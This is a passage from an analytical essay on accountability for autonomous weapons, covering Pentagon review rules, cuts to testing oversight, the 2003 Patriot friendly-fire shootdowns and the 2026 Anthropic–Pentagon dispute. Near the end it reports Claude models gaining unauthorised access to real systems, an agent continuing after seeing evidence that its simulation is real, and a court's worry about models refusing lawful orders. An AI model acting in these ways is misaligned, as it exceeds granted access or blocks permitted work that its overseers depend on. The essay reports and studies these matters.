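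### How often senior officials have reviewed a weapon

Directive 3000.09 adds a review by senior officials to the ordinary testing and legal review of an autonomous weapon. In March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon first issued the directive, a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or the deputy secretary of defense had waived it.

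No later count is public. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon after the 2023 revision. One senior Pentagon expert told the outlet that the process had started, but that he might not be free to talk about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

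Even a count of zero senior reviews would not show that weapons go untested, because the review comes on top of normal testing. A weapon that never reaches the under secretaries may still have been through thorough trials, but it lacks a second check by people outside the programme and a short list of officials who approved it.

The review also has broad exemptions, which the 2023 revision expanded. It does not cover laboratory work, field experiments, or operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone over enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval, as long as it fired only at equipment, such as enemy tanks with people inside.

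The human supervisor of an exempt air defence system no longer has to be in the same place as the weapon, so the weapon may keep firing unsupervised if the network fails. Breaking Defense points out that this could save lives during a missile attack, but could also kill people if the system fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

Just Security reports that the military has fielded some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they are capable of full autonomy, and that only policy requires a person to choose their targets. If a commander under attack lifted that restriction, he might be using the weapon in a mode that its testers had barely tried.

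### Waivers

Any of the officials who conduct the senior review can ask the deputy secretary to waive it for "urgent military need", according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Congress has responded by requiring the Pentagon, since the bill for fiscal year 2024, to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive. The next year's bill required annual reports, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

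The bill for fiscal year 2026 added waivers. The Pentagon must notify the committees within 30 days of issuing one and give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may include a classified annex, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The notice is a modest check, since it may arrive a month after the waiver, by which time the weapon may have been in combat. The law does not require anyone to publish it. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon need not tell Congress if a waiver outlasts its expected duration, so an emergency measure could run for years without further notice.

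A waiver still helps anyone trying to assign blame, because it shows that a named official knew the weapon had missed a normal check and gave a reason for going ahead. It doesn't show that the official was wrong, since skipping a second review might have been sensible if the need was real and engineers had tested the weapon properly.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), sets the military two aims that may conflict, which are to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that its AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, partly through rigorous testing.

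The memorandum's definition of robustness is surprisingly demanding because it requires a system to maintain its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers can rarely supply evidence of that, so officials are more likely to treat it as an aspiration than as a requirement.

The memorandum also commits commanders to remaining accountable, in a passage about the civil liberties and privacy of Americans. That passage does not settle who is responsible when a weapon kills people abroad.

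Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected a week later. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weakening the safeguards could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by denying the United States the use of bases or airspace. He added that the prospect of losing that access gives enemies a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He asked Hegseth to explain by 26 June how the new directive would prevent this, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to civilian harm.

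Gallego's point about enemies also applies to testing. A weapon tested only against enemies who want to hide may be unprepared for an enemy who wants it to fire.

Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He is probably right about reliability in hitting the enemy, but less so about reliability in sparing people who surrender.

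The deadline fell on 3 September. In early December 2026 the 2023 text was still the latest published version, so nobody outside the government could tell whether a newer one existed or what it required of testers. If the Pentagon has changed the directive privately, the defence committees should know, because the law requires that they be notified.

Congress may write some of the rules itself. Basumallik and colleagues compared the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 defence bill in July. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping an autonomous weapon's use of force. The Senate version is more detailed. NOTUS reports that it would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share its safety testing with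 Congress. The Senate version does not directly address waivers.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent check on testing, and it wrote the manual requiring a test set that developers never see. Congress created the office in 1983 after weapons such as the M16 rifle had failed badly in service. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff.

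GAO audited the results from January to June 2026. Its auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order and interviewed officials at the office and elsewhere in the Pentagon, but did not test any weapons. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, though staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025. It also reports that the number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for at least four years.

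The number of programmes per authorised civilian, a crude measure of workload, rose from about 2.1 to about 3.8, even after the partial recovery. The real increase was probably larger, because the same order ended the office's contractor support. Staff told the auditors that they were covering programmes outside their expertise and mentioned gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Members of the armed services committees wrote in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the loss of contractors cut staff off from the central store of test data for about two months.

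Some programmes left the list for reasons such as finished testing, cancellation or a merger. The most relevant figure for new weapons is the share of programmes overseen on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that lets the services skip some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, or about 14%, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. Staff warned that the services could use the fast track to avoid legally required operational tests.

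The other 95 or so programmes may still have been tested, since the services run tests of their own. GAO did not report how many of the 110 programmes involve autonomous weapons, or identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would have caught. But it concluded that the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

The word "undocumented" matters here, because a fault that nobody recorded gives the commander an excuse.

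According to the committee members' letter, the Pentagon had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports, a public source of information about faults, from the office's website by 31 July 2026. The members also wrote that the Pentagon had not acted on any of the 13 recommendations in GAO's December 2025 report on testing policy.

### Ten AI projects

A second audit came closer to the people building the systems. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different AI project. The projects included software that identifies targets automatically, processes surveillance or supports tactical decisions. According to Eisner, the officials gave these answers:

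| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding | 3 |

The tenets are six non-binding principles from a 2021 memo. They stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some of the projects were at an early stage and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

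Ten projects are a small part of the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had counted by February, and GAO chose them from selected parts of the department. Even if it had drawn them at random, a result of three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%. So the survey shows that these practices exist but not how common they are.

The first answer is arguably the best news, though it sounds the worst. A team that has identified a risk has foreseen it, and if the team tells the commander, the commander can foresee it too. The other four officials may have had safe projects, or their teams may not have looked for risks.

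The third answer is more worrying for anyone who wants to base blame on foresight. The commander whose weapon began hitting one protected object in ten could discover this within about 20 engagements, but only if somebody checked what it had hit. Three officials close to the work couldn't say whether anyone would make equivalent checks on their own projects.

Few staff are available to help them. GAO found that the responsible AI division had authority to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February and was unlikely to fill more. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on staffing and coordination but had not carried them out by 22 October.

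The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed. GAO reports that under a strategy Hegseth issued in January 2026, the term includes using models free of developers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A project could meet that part of the definition without having a plan for monitoring.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth has defended this trade-off. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, when he announced a new system for buying weapons. According to his January strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". At the end of September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. It should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines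 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

There is a serious argument against requiring so much testing. Soldiers die when a useful weapon arrives late, and nobody investigates the tests that delayed it. The reviewer who would not approve the new insulin made the same kind of mistake. An army that required 30,000 failure-free trials of every drone might never field one, and might lose a war to an army that had drones.

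But Hegseth is comparing risks to American national security, which leaves out many of the people a badly tested autonomous weapon endangers, such as civilians near its targets and enemy soldiers who try to surrender. A weapon that treats them badly may not raise operational risk as the Pentagon would measure it.

Haste is also a much better reason to skip long tests than short ones. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon strikes protected objects in fewer than one engagement in ten, testers need only 29 clean trials. A team could fly those without warheads in a few days, ideally in a place that resembles the town where the army is going. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 100 times as many trials. So haste can excuse a commander who did not know about a rare fault, but it seldom excuses anyone for missing a frequent one.

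### Ukraine

Ukraine has better reasons to hurry than the United States, since it is fighting an invader that keeps changing its jamming and camouflage. It also has a stricter legal duty on paper, because it is a party to Additional Protocol I and so bound by Article 36. Public accounts of its AI-guided drones contain far more about how they perform than about who approved them and after what tests.

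Engineers keep retraining the models on footage from the front, so much of the testing happens in combat. The evidence comes from front-line conditions, including jamming, that no proving ground can match. A developer with last week's footage may be able to predict next week's mistakes better than an American official can from excellent trials held in a desert two years earlier. The drawback is that the first mistakes happen among real people.

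This has been less dangerous in Ukraine than it might be elsewhere, for two reasons. A pilot usually picks the target before the software takes over, so the software seldom decides whom to attack. Ukraine also does much of its fighting on its own land, where the civilians at risk are often its own citizens and investigators can sometimes reach the wreck. That gives the army a motive and a means to discover its errors, though much less so behind Russian lines.

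An army that copied Ukraine's rapid retraining but sent autonomous weapons into another country would lose most of these advantages. It would rely on battlefield reports to correct its weapons but would seldom learn whom they had killed.

### What weak testing does to the argument

Weak testing makes a weapon's behaviour harder to foresee, which supports the premise that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. It also creates a human fault, which the argument for a responsibility gap has to rule out. The people at fault for the testing are mostly not the people who then find the weapon harder to predict.

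A lieutenant who receives a weapon with an undocumented fault can truthfully say he had no warning of it. Even if he had read in the news that the test office had lost most of its staff, he would know only that some weapon may have a hidden fault. He loses the excuse if he knows that nobody tested this weapon for the task he has in mind.

The fault lies higher up, with whoever skipped the tests or decided that the weapon didn't need them. Whether that person is to blame for the deaths depends on what the tests would have shown. Suppose an official cancels a planned series of 149 trials, and the weapon later destroys an ambulance, killing the people inside. If the weapon strikes protected objects once in 50 engagements, the trials would have had about a 95% chance of exposing the problem, so cancelling them very probably led to the deaths. If the rate is once in 5,000 engagements, the chance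 was only about 3%. The official was just as careless, but the trials would almost certainly have found no problem, and the army would have used the weapon anyway.

Blaming an army for lax testing closes the responsibility gap much better for common faults than for rare ones, because even a careful army would have trouble finding the rare ones.

Defenders of the existing rules argue that whoever fields an unpredictable weapon has broken a rule. That argument would be harder to make if a revised directive no longer required realistic tests, because an officer could then deploy a weapon whose behaviour nobody had established without breaking any Pentagon rule. The laws of war would still forbid him to use a weapon that nobody can direct at a lawful target. The moral case against the people who relaxed the rule would also remain, because publicly accepting a risk does not justify taking it.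 But Hegseth's statements show only that he expected some imperfection. To blame him for a particular kind of killing, one would need to show that he had, or should have sought, more specific information, such as the risks that six of GAO's ten officials said their teams had identified.

The blame may also be hard to divide among the secretary who cut the office, the director who shortened its list of programmes, the overworked analyst who approved a test plan in an unfamiliar field, and the service that chose the fast track. Several people did something wrong, so this resembles the ferry disaster more than a true responsibility gap. Investigators would still need records to establish who did what, and missing monitoring data would make that harder.

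Current policy tends to place responsibility on the people who use a weapon rather than those who oversee its testing. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". The House draft would have the Pentagon identify whoever authorises, supervises and stops the use of force, which is useful after a reckless launch. But if the fault lies in a cancelled test, the person who authorised the launch may have had the least chance of foreseeing the strike, and the draft's list, as Basumallik and colleagues quote it, does not include the official who cancelled the test.

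## Whether deep learning made the premise stronger

The person who launches a badly tested weapon is often the one least able to foresee what it will do. This was already true in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Engineers had written the Patriot's rules by hand, without machine learning, so the case helps to show how much of the unpredictability of modern weapons is new.

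### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer sorts them into types such as aircraft and ballistic missiles. Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun descending towards a base in Kuwait. A nearby battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

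The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an inquiry that found eight contributory factors. The rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler form of IFF, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace around them.

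The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. One airman died.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also examined the shootdowns. It found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

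The crews did decide to fire, so in these cases Patriot was not an autonomous weapon in the full sense. Shooting down an ally by mistake is also not what Sparrow had in mind. But the crews had little time to do more than approve the computer's recommendation. The British inquiry says they had about a minute in the case of the Tornado, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army, says they had less than ten seconds.

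### Who could have foreseen them

Two of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the war (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. When friendly aircraft are so common, even a tiny chance of mistaking one for a missile can make a large share of engagements mistakes.

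A failure rate of one in 20,000 is far too low to find by random testing. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would have needed about 60,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate was lower than that. On those figures, the shootdowns look like good evidence for the premise that nobody could have foreseen them.

However, the Army already knew about both problems without running 60,000 trials. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Later software did not fully fix this, and the crews' training did not cover it. IFF had also performed poorly in many training exercises, so the Defense Science Board wrote that its failure in the war was "not exactly a surprise". An aircraft with dead IFF descending towards a battery must have faced a risk much higher than one in 20,000, and someone could have worked that out before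 the war.

Hawley writes that the culture of the crews' units emphasised "trusting the system without question". US Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). So the premise was roughly true of the crews who fired, but false of the organisation that trained and equipped them.

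It is harder to say who in the organisation was to blame. Hawley describes how Patriot gradually changed over 25 years from a system people operated to one they mostly supervised, while training and procedures failed to keep up. Many people contributed to that, and perhaps none of them decided that crews should stop questioning the computer.

### Was it a different kind of unpredictability?

The Tornado inquiry could look at the classifier's rules, see that they were too broad, and say what better rules would have been based on. Investigators of a neural network usually can't do that. Before the war, an engineer could have compared the rules with the published speed and height procedures for aircraft returning to the base. A neural network would have had no rules to compare, but the engineer could still have run recorded landings through it to see how it classified them.

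Both checks depend on somebody thinking of landings. Readable rules make a mistake easier to find once people look in the right place, but people still have to work out where to look. In this respect the hand-coded weapon was no better than a learned one would have been.

The failure also required several things to go wrong together. The Tornado would probably have survived if its IFF had worked, or if the Patriot crew had waited, since the system would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. UNIDIR argued in 2016 that accidents are inevitable in systems with many interacting parts and little slack between them, because people can understand each part and still be surprised by how the parts interact. It drew this lesson from nuclear reactors and space shuttles, which had failed this way without machine learning.

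Hand-written rules are easier to repair than neural networks, because an engineer who narrows a rule can usually work out which other cases the change will affect. Retraining a network can improve it in one place and make it worse in another, as happened with the detectors trained on drone footage of Chinese cities. But repairing Patriot took more than editing rules. When the Army tested new software meant to address the problems from Iraq, Hawley found that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still far too frequent, partly because the crews' training had not improved enough.

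### What deep learning changed

Deep learning greatly reduced average error rates. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to identify the main object in a photograph. The winner's error rate fell from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015, after entrants switched to deep networks. This is generally good news for a commander who cares only about how often a weapon errs.

He may also care where the errors fall. Suppose an old weapon strikes the wrong target once in 20 engagements, and a new one that uses a neural network does so once in 200. Over 400 engagements he should expect 20 wrongful strikes from the old weapon and two from the new one. But if he knows that 19 of the old weapon's 20 happen when a civilian truck is parked beside something hot, he can keep it away from such places and expect about one. He can't do the same with the new weapon, because he can't tell in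 advance where its errors will happen.

The old weapon will be safer only if the commander knows about the trucks and acts on that knowledge. The Army knew about Patriot's problems and did not act on them well enough. The new weapon is much better for a careless commander.

A bigger change is that deep learning lets armies build weapons that attempt tasks for which nobody could write adequate rules. A Harpy drone needs only a radar's signature, and few civilian objects resemble a military radar. But nobody could write a rule in terms of pixels that covers every armoured vehicle under every kind of foliage, let alone every way a person might surrender. So even if deep learning makes autonomous weapons more reliable at each task, it may lead armies to use them in places where a mistake is more likely to kill a civilian.

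Engineers also lost a way of checking the software. UNIDIR pointed out in 2016 that nobody could formally prove how machine-learning systems would behave, although many safety-critical programs had to have such proofs. Researchers can now prove some narrow properties of networks, for example that no small change to a particular image will alter its label. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the software should do, and nobody has exactly defined an ambulance in terms of pixels.

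The loss is real but easy to exaggerate. Even if an engineer had proved that Patriot's computer applied its rules perfectly, the computer would still have classified the Tornado as a missile, because the rules were wrong.

### Mistakes and reasons

Deep learning has mostly strengthened the claim that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, which is the version of the premise Sparrow relied on least. In his example, an aircraft bombs soldiers it knows are surrendering, for reasons of its own. An image classifier that labels an ambulance as a military truck has no such reasons and is only making a mistake. Sparrow conceded that officers can be held responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable, as they are for artillery.

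So the evidence about learned classifiers gives some support to writers such as Holland Michel, who emphasise how hard failures are to anticipate, but almost none to the claim that a machine's own choice comes between the commander and the killing.

General-purpose models may bring the older picture closer to reality. People can connect large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to other software and use them as agents that carry out tasks in many steps. Just Security describes what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions, and finds it unclear where this fits in the Pentagon's definitions of autonomy. Such models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and the risk is greater when they act with little supervision, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's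 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Such access could happen, for example, if people tell a model it is working in a simulation and it carries on after encountering evidence that its surroundings are real.

A drone's operators might tell the agent controlling it that a town is empty, and the agent might go on treating the town as empty after its camera showed washing on a line. This mistake would differ from a classifier's error or a stray shell because the agent would have had evidence that people lived there.

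An agent like this would still differ from Sparrow's aircraft, because it would be pursuing a task people had given it and not a motive of its own. More importantly, an officer can easily understand this kind of failure, because soldiers also fail to look hard enough when they have been told a place is empty. In this respect, an agent's failures might be easier to foresee than a classifier's, at least once people have seen it fail a few times.

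A commander who had good reason to expect the atrocity would not be excused, even if the agent really chose its targets for its own reasons.

### Does consistency keep up with capability?

A model can improve on average and still be erratic. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of AI models by Kelly and colleagues (November 2026), the five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently.

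If the questions stood for a weapon's engagements, the single-try score would better indicate how often the model goes wrong, about 3% of the time. The consistent score would show how many kinds of situation carry some risk, about 14%. On at least a tenth of the questions, then, a typical top model could either give the right answer or fail to.

That makes errors harder to locate. A commander who kept the weapon out of every situation where it had failed even once in testing would avoid the steady failures but only some of the occasional ones. To find more of those, testers would have to repeat each case many times. Repetition adds little with a frozen classifier, but it helps with a language model, which usually generates its answers with some randomness.

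Occasional errors also accumulate when an agent works in steps. If it makes 20 judgements in a row, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, it will get all 20 right only about 54% of the time. A good agent may notice and correct some of its mistakes, so the true figure could be higher.

A narrower study suggests that consistency on easy cases is a poor guide to consistency on hard ones. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reordered the answer options in multiple-choice questions, which should make no difference. Reproductions of a model called Jev changed their answers to about 28% to 31% of easy questions and 61% to 63% of hard ones. Every model tested changed more answers on hard questions, although on questions with ten options the increase was smaller for the other language models than for Jev.

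Exam questions are very different from combat, and Jev may be unusually sensitive to order. But an agent that picks from a list of possible targets could have the same weakness, and its testers might miss it if they always presented the list in the same order.

Such inconsistency supports the premise for single acts, since even the model's makers can't predict which answer it will give next time. It supports the premise much less for error rates, because testers can measure how inconsistent a model is. A deployer who has seen a figure like 86% knows that one success in a given situation doesn't guarantee another.

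### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic publicly told the Pentagon that its general-purpose models were not ready for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had been using Claude under terms that prohibited that use and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

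On 26 February its chief executive published his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but wrote that current frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them and that such weapons need guardrails that do not yet exist. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

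The Pentagon mainly answered a different question, which was who should decide. According to an account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later said operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

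When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued over both designations, and on 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

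On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to rehear the case.

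Both sides therefore appealed to unpredictability. Anthropic feared that a model would attack when it shouldn't, and the Pentagon feared that one would stop when it was needed. At a hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools helped justify the government's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A model that refuses an order is a little like Sparrow's child soldier, who might always do something else. But if its makers trained it to refuse, they can foresee refusals in general and answer for them.

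Amodei's statement is moderately good evidence about reliability. Anthropic knows its models well, and it kept its position even though, by its own account, doing so lost it billions of dollars in business. But it was also defending its own policy in a public quarrel, and the statement includes no error rate. The statement also concerns frontier models rather than narrow target recognisers like those on Ukrainian drones, and Anthropic and its competitors have released better models since February.

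The premise matters more as a warning. Sparrow thought that a maker who warns the buyer about a weapon's mistakes passes responsibility to whoever uses it. An officer who put one of these models in charge of a weapon today could hardly claim that nobody had told him it might kill the wrong people, though he could fairly say that the warning gave him no idea how often or in what circumstances. That would be a reason to have somebody measure this before the weapon flew. If the army had turned down help with that work and done none of its own, the refusal would count against whoever decided on it.
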